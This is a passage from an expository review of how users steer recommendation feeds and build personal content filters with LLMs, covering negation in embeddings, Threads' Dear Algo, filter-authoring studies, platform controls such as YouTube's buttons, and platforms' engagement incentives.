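Adding the user's own sentence avoids this risk, because no model has to write it. With a ready-made sentence, LLM scoring did as well on all 128 warnings as on the 75 that remained. But when Llama didn't refuse, having it rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence (−0.038 compared with −0.027). Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewriting removes statements that contradict the new one. A service could keep the user's sentence word for word and have a model point out anything in the rest of the profile that conflicts with it.

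### Why embeddings are bad at "not"

An embedding mostly records what a text is about, and "horror" and "no horror" are both about horror. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for history and one for horror. A request for "history films" might be (1, 0). Adding "no horror" makes horror one of the subjects of the request, which might change its numbers to (0.8, 0.6). The system then compares both requests with two films:

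| Film | Embedding | Match with "history films" | Match with "history films, no horror" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary about the Black Death | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Horror film about the Black Death | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The horror film ranks first only because the user asked not to see it.

Other embedding models have the same problem as the one in SteerEval. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) tested two models from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family on 3,452 searches that excluded something, such as a search for one airport's location that ruled out another airport. Although the models had about 90,000 documents to choose from, they ranked the document about the excluded subject in the top five in 73 to 89 per cent of searches.

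Their remedy leaves the embeddings alone. GPT-4o mini picks out the excluded part of the request, and the system subtracts each document's match with that part:

new score = match with the whole request − β × match with the excluded part

In the example, "horror" by itself is (0, 1), which matches the horror film at 0.8 and the documentary at 0. With β at 0.3, the horror film's score falls to 0.96 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72, below the documentary's 0.80. In the real tests, the same β reduced the share of searches that returned the excluded document in the top five to between 39 and 54 per cent. The document the search was meant to find still appeared about 93 or 94 per cent of the time, almost as often as before.

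A β of 1 removed nearly all the excluded documents, but the right document then appeared in only about 80 per cent of searches. The penalty doesn't distinguish documents about the excluded subject from documents that mention it in passing. If someone rules out an actor, for instance, a page about a suitable film may drop out of the results because that actor has a small part.

Training can also make embeddings account for "not". CTRL-Rec multiplies two lists of numbers too, but it was trained on Llama's judgements, which would give a zombie film a low score for a request for horror without zombies. Its model for requests can therefore produce a negative number where its model for films produces a positive one, which lowers the film's score. When Carroll and colleagues asked for films with the mood of *Her*, a romance between a man and his operating system, "but not about AI", the top five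 included *Once* and *Garden State*, and none was about AI. One example doesn't show how reliable this is, but Öncel and colleagues' retrained system also learned to respond to dislikes once its training data included some.

### Turning a request into a rule

An exclusion can also bypass embeddings altogether. Dear Algo, a feature of Meta's social network Threads, lets people steer their feeds with requests such as "less politics". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, explain that an LLM splits each request into wanted and unwanted subjects and matches them to tags from a fixed list. A request for more women's basketball analysis but fewer score spoilers becomes a rule of roughly this form:

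women's basketball AND analysis AND NOT score spoilers

Retrieval looks for posts that satisfy the rule, so the request affects which candidates the system finds. The system can save the rule and apply it to new posts without calling the LLM again. A request can remain active for up to seven days. Another LLM may re-rank the small set of posts that retrieval finds.

A rule like this applies "not" literally, but it excludes every post tagged as a spoiler, when the user asked only for *fewer* spoilers. The system also needs a suitable tag. It could probably find one for basketball, but Ines's distinction between congratulating a friend and boasting would be much harder to express as a tag.

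Meta chose to risk missing relevant posts to keep irrelevant ones out, because a mistake in a saved request can recur for days. In one check, people reviewed 89 posts that Meta's automatic judge, also an LLM, had accepted as relevant. They judged 84 relevant and the other five partly relevant. But the judge had accepted fewer than half of the 176 posts in the same sample that people considered relevant. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline posts, so the judge probably misses a smaller share of relevant posts in ordinary use.

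In another test, the system tried to fill 20 places for each of 72 requests. When it searched with the words people had typed, it filled an average of 5.6 places with posts that the judge rated as a good match. The full method, in which an LLM rewrote the search and chose the tags, raised the average to 7.7. Even so, more than half the places held a weaker match or nothing. A request may be too narrow for the posts that exist that day, which no retrieval method can fix.

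People used Threads more in the week after a request than in the week before. Sessions rose by 6 per cent among those who posted a request publicly, by 4 per cent among those who adopted someone else's, and by 9 per cent among those who made one privately. There was no comparison group, and people may be more likely to write a request when they are already becoming more interested in the app. Wang and colleagues propose an experiment that would switch saved requests on for some users and off for others, and measure whether people get what they asked for before looking at how much they use the app.

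## How well can people build their own filters?

Someone who asks for fewer score spoilers can put up with an occasional one. A filter has less room for error because it either removes or keeps each post. It can remove posts the user wanted to see or keep ones they didn't want to see.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a cycling channel gets 1,000 comments, and its owner would want 50 of them removed. Her filter removes 40 of those 50, along with 20 comments she would have kept. Precision is the share of removed comments that are unwanted, which is 40/60, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removes, which is 40/50, or 80 per cent.

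The filter made the right decision on 970 of the 1,000 comments, so its accuracy is 97 per cent. This sounds excellent until one notices that a filter that removed nothing would score 95 per cent. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Her filter's F1 score is 0.73. She could also make it more cautious or stricter, with results like these:

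| Filter | Comments removed | Wanted comments lost | Unwanted comments missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 1 | 26 | 96% | 48% |
| Original | 60 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 80% |
| Strict | 150 | 101 | 1 | 33% | 98% |

The best filter depends on how many wanted comments she would give up to avoid seeing one unwanted comment. The cautious filter is best if she would give up only one, the original if she would give up five, and the strict one if she would give up more than nine.

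In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) heard from people who wanted very different amounts of filtering. One would rather lose good posts than see bad ones, because there are always more posts in the feed. Another feared an echo chamber and wanted to know what people were saying, even if they found it crazy and frustrating.

### From word lists to sliders

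The oldest personal filter is a list of forbidden words, which most platforms offer. Users understand it at once, but they have to think of every word and spelling, and the list blocks a word whatever the context. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed an Australian who said that a word many people find highly offensive is usually harmless in Australia. Other interviewees pointed out that blocking a slur also hides conversations among people who have reclaimed it. The tool FilterBuddy improves on the basic list by suggesting spelling variants and letting users share lists, which saves work but doesn't help with context.

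Gobo, a research tool from 2019, offered sliders for qualities such as rudeness. With this kind of filter, a ready-made model scores each post and the user decides how high a score to allow, but the user can't change what the model counts as rude. When Jhaver and colleagues tested sliders for "toxicity", one participant couldn't see why the system treated one insult as worse than another.

For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) discussed filters for ableist comments, which demean disabled people, with 23 disabled social media users. One thought "mildly ableist" sounded like a joke, like asking someone who had been punched whether it was a mild punch. Most preferred to switch off particular types of comment. One woman could joke about patronising remarks but felt unsafe when people left sexual comments on her nail tutorials. A list of types suits her if the designer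 has included the right ones, but with an LLM she could define her own.

### Labels, rules or prompts?

Wang and colleagues compared three ways for people to define what they want removed. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person first marked 100 real YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal answer key. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each method, in random order:

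- **Labels.** The person marks more comments, and a simple statistical model learns from them. The system picks the comments it is least sure about.
- **Rules.** The person lists phrases and combines them, for example to remove comments that contain both an insult and the name of a party, unless they mention gun rights. An LLM suggests similar phrases.
- **Prompts.** The person describes unwanted comments in ordinary language and can add examples. A preview version of GPT-4 then judges each comment.

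The table gives the differences between the finished filters in percentage points:

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |

Prompts had clearly higher recall and F1 than rules or labels. On average, people wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments, and with higher recall, prompts caught roughly eight more of these than rules did and seven more than labels did. Precision differed clearly only between rules and labels, and accuracy hardly differed among the three.

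Prompts worked quickly but then stopped improving. On average, they reached 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes, while the recall of rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes. Precision stalled for both prompts and rules because people tended to describe new kinds of unwanted comments instead of narrowing their existing descriptions, which they found harder.

GPT-4 also made mistakes that people couldn't explain. It removed "Jessica is the best" and sometimes kept a comment that a person had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove. In response, some people wrote prompts that amounted to word lists, and four added more than five examples. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but no model can know what a particular person considers an attack rather than a jibe unless that person conveys it.

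No method was a clear favourite. Labels suited people who could recognise unwanted comments but couldn't describe them, and these people found labels the least demanding method. Prompts were easiest for people with a clear general idea, such as no calls for violence. Rules were easiest for filtering out a particular subject. One participant said she would use them if a bombing had affected her personally, since a short list of words would cover the subject. Rules also appealed to people who wanted to know exactly why a comment had disappeared.

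The methods also differed in how much unpleasant material people had to read while building a filter. People looked at about 130 comments when they used labels or rules, but only 53 when they used prompts. This matters to someone building a filter to avoid such comments.

All three filters would probably have lower precision in everyday use, because the researchers chose comments so that about half were toxic. Suppose a filter catches 80 per cent of unwanted posts and wrongly removes 10 per cent of the others. If 350 of 1,000 posts are unwanted, it removes 280 of them and 65 others, so its precision (the share of removed posts that are unwanted) is 81 per cent. If only 20 are unwanted, it removes 16 of them and 98 others, and its precision falls to 14 per cent, even though it is just as good at telling posts apart.

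### Turning corrections into a better prompt

Popowski and colleagues designed interviews that improve a description before anyone uses it. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that uses the filter's mistakes to improve the description afterwards.

A Promptimizer filter consists of a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what not to catch, and four examples. An LLM judges each comment five times, with the surrounding comments in a different order each time, and the majority verdict decides. If the five verdicts differ, the description is probably unclear about that comment, so the system chooses such comments for a new user to label.

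Suppose the owner of the cycling channel has a filter for comments that mock slow riders, and it catches a friend's "You ride like my gran, see you Sunday." She selects this mistake, and the LLM suggests possible reasons why it was wrong. She picks "friendly teasing" and edits it to say that the writer should clearly know her. The LLM then proposes changes to the filter, such as a new line under what not to catch. The system tests each change on the comments she has already labelled and shows how many mistakes it would fix and how many it would cause, and she chooses one. If the filter has made too many mistakes to go through individually, the system can group them by likely cause so that she can correct a whole group at once.

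The researchers compared Promptimizer with a fully automatic method, in which an LLM freely rewrites the prompt to fit the user's labels. Sixteen social media users, mostly graduate students, tried both. After three rounds of changes, the two methods performed about equally well on 100 test comments. Yet all 16 people preferred Promptimizer, although it took mental effort, and they thought its filters worked better. They may have noticed improvements that mattered to them but were too rare to affect the test. The work they had put in may also have biased them. Their control also let them change their minds about an earlier label, while the automatic method kept adjusting the prompt to fit it.

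Ten YouTube creators then used the method for three weeks in a tool called Puffin. They built 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments they wanted to find, such as video ideas or travel memories. A man with a channel about natural disasters made a filter for conspiracy theories. While labelling examples, he realised that he didn't have "very clearly formed preferences".

The filters did badly when judging a comment required information that wasn't in it. They couldn't tell whether a comment was irrelevant to a video, because they had no information about the video. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two viewers insulting each other, though she only wanted it to catch attacks on herself. Six of the ten participants were interested in using Puffin after the study. The LLM cost $20 to $30 per person per week, which few small channels would pay.

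### Filtering upsetting recommendations

Creators have a practical reason to maintain a filter, but people who only read a feed may not. In *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension for such readers and tested it on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. People they interviewed beforehand described recommendations that no general rule would remove. One had searched for adult products out of curiosity and kept getting embarrassing suggestions. Another watched horror during the day but hated seeing it at night.

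The extension, DiscomfortFilter, infers a profile from what the person clicks and ignores, then discusses it with them. One woman in the study discovered that Zhihu seemed to have profiled her as interested in conflicts between wives and mothers-in-law. DiscomfortFilter turned her complaint into a rule, which she could edit before it took effect. An LLM, Qwen2-72B, then checked every recommendation against the active rules and kept a log of what it hid and why. She learned from the log that the filter had also hidden posts about a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction. Such rules can reveal a lot about a person, a problem covered in "What does stating one's values reveal, and how can it be protected?"

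Twenty-four people used the extension for a week, then each judged ten posts it had hidden from them and ten it had shown. They agreed with 173 of the 240 removals, a precision of 72 per cent. They would have hidden 32 of the 240 posts it had shown. Liu and colleagues calculate recall as 173/(173 + 32), or 84 per cent.

That figure is too high for a real feed, because the sample contained equal numbers of hidden and shown posts, while the extension showed almost eight times as many posts as it hid. Applying the same rates to an average person's week gives a different result:

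| | Posts per person | Share unwanted | Unwanted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 124 | 72% | 89 |
| Shown | 969 | 13% | 129 |

By this estimate, the extension removed 89 unwanted posts and missed 129, a recall of about 41 per cent. All the participants still preferred it to Zhihu's "Not Interested" button.

Seven of the 24 said the LLM stretched their rules too far. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer filter, MAP-V, designed to prevent this by dividing the work among several models. One model only describes a post's image. Another decides whether a rule applies, and its instructions require explicit evidence in the text or image. If the user appeals a removal, a third model suggests a narrower rule.

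On 473 deliberately confusing posts, MAP-V wrongly blocked 52, while an imitation of DiscomfortFilter wrongly blocked 202. MAP-V's precision was still only 61 per cent, and its recall was 87 per cent. Without images, recall dropped to 14 per cent, because many of the posts combined an innocent title with a picture the user wouldn't want. Adding images without dividing the work increased the number of wrongful blocks to 324. Even the two experts who labelled the posts disagreed about a fifth of them.

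Nineteen people then used MAP-V for seven days on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform. It checked 66,603 posts and blocked 5,103, using 746 rules. More than half of these rules applied to at most two posts, which suggests that such dislikes are personal. The reported precision was 96 per cent.

### Mistakes the owner never sees

Zhang and colleagues calculated their figure of 96 per cent by counting every block as correct unless the user appealed. They report that a random audit supported this method. But people rarely appeal against the removal of a post they haven't looked at. Suppose 30 per cent of a filter's removals are wrong, and its owner checks one removed post in ten and appeals against every mistake she finds. She will appeal against only 3 per cent of removals, so the filter's precision will appear to be 97 per cent when it is really 70 per cent. The 72 per cent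 for DiscomfortFilter is more informative, because people had to look at a sample of what it had hidden.

The same problem can gradually make a filter too broad. Its owner sees every unwanted post that gets through and adds rules to stop the next one. She doesn't see the good posts that those rules remove, so she has no reason to narrow the rules. Regularly checking a random sample of the removed posts would help. If 28 per cent of the removals are wrong, as in the DiscomfortFilter study, a sample of ten has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mistake.

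Checking what a filter hid is less appealing when the hidden posts are abuse. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what they wanted from a filter on Instagram. Over three rounds of surveys, the participants suggested features, rated them and divided points among them. For comments, direct messages and short videos, they gave the most points to choosing whether the filter removes detected hate speech, blurs it, covers it with a warning or moves it to a "review later" folder. For the home feed, they cared even more about the filter distinguishing hate from posts opposing it.

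A folder keeps everything available but out of sight, and the user can open it on a good day or ask a friend to. Blurring a post or covering it with a warning leaves it in place, which makes it harder to forget or resist opening. Heung and colleagues showed people designs that replaced abusive comments with a warning or a milder rewording, with a button to view the original. One participant expected to press it about 80 per cent of the time, just to know what people had written.

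A stated reason may reduce that temptation. Most of Heung and colleagues' participants liked warnings, and some wanted the warning to name the type of abuse. One said that a specific label would make her trust the filter more, while a vague one would make her check whether it was right. For others, even reading that a comment accused them of faking their disability would be too much on a bad day. Participants disliked having an LLM rewrite the insult more politely, which several found patronising. A stated reason also helps the owner see which rule to change when the filter makes a mistake. In MAP-V's field test, a single rule caused 43 per cent of the appeals.

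Some hidden posts are dangerous to miss. One person Jhaver and colleagues interviewed had received rape threats and wanted to see threatening posts because they might give warning of an attack. Heung and colleagues recommend that a filter notify its owner of death threats. For threats, recall matters far more than precision, because missing one could leave the owner unprepared for an attack, while a false alarm causes only a moment's fright. The same filter may therefore need a strict setting for hiding insults and a very sensitive one for raising an alarm.

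### The people without the filter

Several of Heung and colleagues' participants objected that a personal filter leaves the abuse online. Other disabled people can still see it, and the person who wrote it faces no consequences. If strangers are spreading a rumour about someone, hiding it from that person may make things worse, since everyone else can read it and the victim can no longer answer.

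This objection applies to some filters more than others. A creator can use Puffin to delete comments from her own channel, which protects her viewers too, but she can't remove posts from other people's pages.

The usual reply is that platforms should still remove the worst content for everyone and leave the rest to personal filters. Jhaver and colleagues' participants all agreed that platforms should remove calls for violence, for example. Beyond such cases, people disagree too much for one rule to suit them all. For half of the gun-control comments in Wang and colleagues' experiment, at most 75 per cent of participants agreed on whether to keep or remove the comment. One of Jhaver and colleagues' participants also didn't see hiding a post from himself as censorship, because others could still read it. Critics see it as a weakness that personal filters leave posts visible to others, but this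 also makes the filters acceptable for posts that only some people mind.

The reply is weaker when a platform moderates poorly. Heung and colleagues' participants complained that moderators often don't recognise ableism, and a filter could make moderation worse if the people most likely to report ableist comments stop seeing them. A filter could reduce that risk by offering to report what it hides.

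Hiding offensive posts doesn't seem to change how people behave, either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the first, the platform hid offensive comments after users had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12 per cent but had no detectable effect on anything else people did. Because that reduction was small, the second trial hid posts and comments from the newsfeed as soon as a model rated them offensive enough. Behaviour still didn't change. The platform ran these filters, and the trials changed what readers saw, so the trials can't show how people who post abuse would react if most of their audience filtered them out.

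## Do people use the controls that platforms give them?

A personal filter helps only the people who find it and set it up, while a platform can put controls in front of everyone who opens its app. Since late 2025, several platforms have started letting users describe in words what they want to see.

### What the platforms offer

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has introduced several of these controls. On Instagram, "Your Algorithm" lists the topics that the system predicts a person likes, and the person can add or remove topics. Each topic has sample videos that help people see what it covers, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Instagram introduced the control for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026.

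Dear Algo, the Threads feature that turns requests into rules about tags, lets people ask for more or less of something in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the poster's feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change. In June 2026 Meta added a private version called Your Algo. Users pick topics and choose whether the request lasts one, three or seven days, according to AlternativeTo's *Threads hits 500M users, launches private feed controls*.

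Facebook followed in October 2026 with a box for typed requests, which covers both the main feed and Reels. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta promises recommendations will adapt within the same session. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can answer in their own words.

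Bluesky went further with Attie, an AI assistant it opened for testing in March 2026. Users describe a feed, such as experimental music from people in their network, and a coding agent builds it. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* points out that Attie is a separate app, so people who don't want it can ignore it.

In 2025, TikTok added sliders for broad topics such as travel and sport, Pinterest let people ask for fewer AI-generated images in some categories, and YouTube tested a home feed based on a typed request. X's ranking formula takes the "not interested" button into account by heavily penalizing posts on which a user is predicted to press it.

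None of these controls includes a question about how much people value caring or tradition. Facebook's box would accept Ines's sentence about congratulating friends and not boasting, but the ranking may not be able to apply it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a June 2026 statement by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, who called topics "only the start" and said that Instagram was working on letting users request people, moods and types of content. A mood is closer to a value than a topic is, but a request for cheerful posts could still bring up boasts.

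The time limits on Threads also suit topics better than values. Three days is about right for avoiding television spoilers. Someone who wants less cruelty in their feed probably wants that next month too, and would have to renew a seven-day request 52 times a year. TNW's *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control* observes that Meta keeps the final say because requests expire.

A request can have a longer effect if the user's behaviour supports it. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that people who engage with many of the requested posts train the main algorithm to keep showing such posts. So if Ines asks for posts about neighbours helping each other and then likes them, the change may last. If she asks for *less* mockery, she can't reinforce her request this way, because she can't engage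 with posts she doesn't see. Once the request expires, her old clicks on infuriating posts may affect her feed again. Hayes also says Threads rejects requests for content it doesn't allow or recommend, and for content it has too little of.

### Do the buttons work?

Platforms offered buttons for rejecting a post or video long before they accepted typed requests. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of YouTube's buttons. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. In a control group, it sent nothing.

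Mozilla then collected more than 500 million recommendations and looked for videos similar to those people had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of a sample of pairs, and a model trained on their judgements handled the rest. Compared with the control group, the four kinds of feedback prevented these shares of unwanted recommendations:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
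|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Suppose someone sees 100 recommendations a day and five of them resemble videos they have rejected. "Not interested" would prevent 11 per cent of those five, or about one unwanted video every two days, which hardly anyone would notice. Blocking a channel prevented more, but many channels may cover the same subject.

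YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to remove whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable point up to a degree, since a person who dislikes one video about a war may still want news about the war. But the label "Not interested" suggests that the button does more than YouTube intended.

A later test gave a very different result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method on each account to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method had much effect on the recommendations shown next to a video.

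The two tests don't necessarily conflict. The automated accounts had an artificial history dominated by one subject, and they pressed the button more persistently than most people would. Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing history and pressed it when they felt like it. A control can work well when used persistently but do little when used occasionally. Both tests were done before typed requests were available, so they can't show whether those work better.

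Part of the difficulty is that a click on one of these controls is ambiguous. In Meta's (2022) example, someone who clicks "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible might want fewer posts by the cousin or fewer about cars. The company used embeddings of people and posts to guess which. Facebook's new follow-up questions let people say what they meant, which seems better than guessing.

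Even when a platform interprets a button press correctly, the effect may not last. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, "Show more" and "Show less" only temporarily change the ranking score of a post and others like it. The same page lists the predictions used in ranking, including how likely a person is to click "Show more" if they have the option. This lets Facebook learn something from a button that few people press, because a model can use their clicks to predict what others would click. However, the people who press such buttons may want different things from everyone else.

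### Why so few people use them

People seem to rarely use the controls that platforms give them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes existing controls as "limited and underutilized". Cunningham and colleagues also report in their 2024 paper on non-engagement signals that users seldom use them.

Many people may have tried a control even if it is rarely used. Liu, Wu and Resnick asked 300 American adults who used YouTube about the "Not interested" button. Forty-four per cent didn't know it existed, but 83 per cent of those who did, or nearly half of all respondents, had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Someone who presses the button twice a year counts as a user in such a survey, while the platform records thousands of videos watched for each press.

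People don't know about the controls partly because of where platforms put them. Most people keep the settings they start with, and if a control is in a submenu, anyone who never looks there keeps the engagement feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends offering choices at sign-up or after a major update, with some that apply to a single post and others that cover a whole topic. Facebook has put its new tools in the menu on every post, so people can reach them when a post annoys them.

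Effort also discourages people from using the controls. Bonsai's users found it easy to build a feed but difficult to keep it useful. Somebody who sorts the accounts they follow into lists, for example, has to go through hundreds of names and then revise the lists as people stop posting or start posting about other subjects. In Barua and colleagues' experiment with YouTube Shorts, people refined their preferences far more often when the software showed them questions about videos as they watched, which suggests that the timing of the effort matters too.

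The lack of a visible effect also discourages people from using controls. In Mozilla's survey of its volunteers, about 39 per cent of those who had used YouTube's controls thought the controls had made no difference. Someone who presses a button five times and sees no change concludes that pressing it is pointless, even if the feed is slightly better than it would have been otherwise. Threads tries to prevent this by labelling the posts it shows because of a user's request. It can't label the posts it leaves out, so someone who asks for less politics still has to judge from memory whether the request worked.

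A change far down the feed is also easier to miss. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports data from the Bluesky feed of the same name, which shows posts about research. People were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never appeared higher than fifth. The feed puts the newest posts first, so the difference can't come from an algorithm that places the most appealing posts at the top, although newness itself may attract some likes. A control that moves a post from 30th place to 60th will therefore make little difference to most people's experience.

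People also form their own theories of how a feed works, and some of these lead them to do the wrong thing. Many try to shape their feed by liking certain posts, watching a video twice or visiting a friend's profile, which sometimes helps. But someone who replies to a hateful post to show disapproval may get more posts like it. They may then conclude that their actions don't affect the feed, when in fact their reply led to those posts.

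Low use of these controls is hard to interpret. Most people may be content with a feed ranked by engagement and not want to adjust it, or they may have tried a control once, seen no effect and given up. A platform could distinguish between these explanations by giving a random group of users a control with an obvious effect and seeing whether they kept using it.

Paper Skygest, a Bluesky feed of academic papers, offers some indirect evidence. Between March and September 2025, an average of 1,029 people a day used it, all of whom had found it without advertising. About half of those who got past the first five visits hardly returned after the first week. Among the others, average use 16 weeks later was only slightly lower than in the second week. These people had chosen a feed and stayed with it, but Greenwood and Garg did all the maintenance. Bluesky had more than a million daily users that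 autumn, so the feed reached about one in a thousand, though academic papers wouldn't suit everyone.

### Teaching a feed and keeping a record

Platforms could reduce the effort by letting people teach the feed as they read. People would pick an example, explain which features matter, and check how the feed applies the lesson to other posts. Suppose Ines marks a post about a colleague's prize and adds that the boasting bothers her, not the colleague or the prize. The app shows her three recent posts that it would now move down. One is by a nervous student who has passed her driving test, so Ines puts it back and explains that she likes such news from beginners.

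This deals with the problem of the cousin's convertible because Ines names the feature she objects to. She also sees immediately how the system has interpreted her feedback. The method resembles the one in Promptimizer, where people correct a filter through its mistakes, but here Ines gives feedback in the feed, and it can promote posts as well as remove them. However, she has to stop reading to give it. She might do so for a few posts a week, which is enough to express a strong dislike but not to describe everything she wants.

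A second design would let users revise those lessons later. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's settings include a log of every instruction the user has given in plain language. Users could edit an old instruction if they changed their mind, or use the "up" and "down" controls next to it if the feed had responded too weakly or too strongly.

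Cheng and colleagues don't specify the arithmetic, but a simple version would give each instruction its own weight in the score:

total = engagement score + w₁ × match with instruction 1 + w₂ × match with instruction 2 + …

Suppose Ines's log contains "more neighbours helping each other", with a weight of 0.1, and "less boasting", with a weight of −0.1. A man on her street writes proudly that he has raised money for a sick child. His post has an engagement score of 0.30 and scores 5 for helping and 3 for boasting. Its total is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.50. A post about a new café has an engagement score of 0.60 and matches neither instruction, so its total stays at 0.60 and it ranks above his.

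If Ines would rather see the fundraiser, she can press "down" next to "less boasting". This halves that weight to −0.05, which raises the fundraiser's total to 0.65 and puts it above the café. Without a log, she might have written a third instruction to counteract the second, and after a year of adding instructions this way, nobody could tell why a post ranked where it did. The log would be even more useful if the app showed which instructions had affected each post, because otherwise Ines could easily press the wrong control.

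The proposal is untested, and Cheng and colleagues expect that reliable ranking from such instructions could be hard to build. A log might also fail to change the recommendations, as with some profiles that people can read. Its advantage over the requests on Threads is that an instruction stays until the user removes it, though the user could set an end date for a passing interest.

Another of their proposals would compare people's goals with what they had read. A user might aim for more political variety, and the app would regularly summarize how far the feed had fallen short and adjust it. This could help people who would never open a log, because the app would show them the mismatch automatically. But it would be difficult for the app to measure variety, or to distinguish an hour of gloomy scrolling from an hour of serious reading.

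### Would a platform lose by it?

Mosseri says in his statement that giving people this power is in Instagram's interest as a business. Meta does have something to gain if people stay longer on a service that they can shape. Typed requests may also be worth something to advertisers, because Meta (2025) announced that it would personalise advertisements using people's interactions with its AI features. (Privacy is the subject of "What does stating one's values reveal, and how can it be protected?")

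But platforms also benefit from predicting behaviour better. According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, Meta's improvements to its recommendations raised time spent by 5 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. A team proposing a control that might reduce viewing time has to compete with teams that can show gains like these. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies often tie employees' performance targets and bonuses to engagement, so a manager may be worse off after a change that reduces engagement, even if the company would eventually benefit.

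The length of experiments makes this worse. The Institute says that most platforms don't withhold a change from a comparison group for longer than a business quarter. Suppose a new control reduces the time each user spends by 2 per cent but also lowers the share of users who quit each month from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent. After three months, total viewing time is still about half a per cent lower than without the control, and the company drops it. After a year, it would have been about 4 per cent higher. These numbers are invented, and a control could just as well lose users, but a company can't distinguish the two cases with a short test.

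*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives the best evidence on what happens when a different ranking replaces the platform's own. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users in the United States to a control group or to one of five new rankings. A browser extension applied each ranking to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for six months around the 2024 presidential election. One ranking inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests. Another ranked posts higher if they had qualities that help people on different sides understand each other, and ranked insults and moral outrage lower.

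Averaged over the five rankings, the results were small:

| Measure | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Political polarisation | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Quality of people's experience, in their own judgement | −0.038 standard deviations |

Time on Facebook fell by an estimated 22 seconds a day, or a little over an hour in six months. For someone who used all three sites, the estimates add up to a loss of 15 seconds a day, because the gain on X made up for only a little over half of the time lost on the other two. The team doesn't know why time on X rose.

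Participants also rated their feelings towards each of the two parties from 0 to 100, and the gap between the ratings narrowed by 1.5 points. There was no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

An important limitation of the experiment, for feeds based on stated values, is that the researchers chose the rankings instead of letting users choose. The quality of people's experience fell slightly, which is consistent with this. The team suggests that it fell because they had done too little testing with users, or because reading about political opponents is depressing. People who had asked for such a feed might mind less, but they might also never ask for it. A platform would then have to choose between respecting what users want and reducing hostility between them.

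The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most use takes place. Participants who found the new ranking dull could still read the ordinary feed there. That could have hidden a larger loss of interest, or it could have made the benefits look smaller than they would be on a platform that adopted the ranking everywhere. The team expects that the benefits were understated, partly because people might write less divisive posts if such posts reached fewer readers.

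### Letting outsiders build the feed

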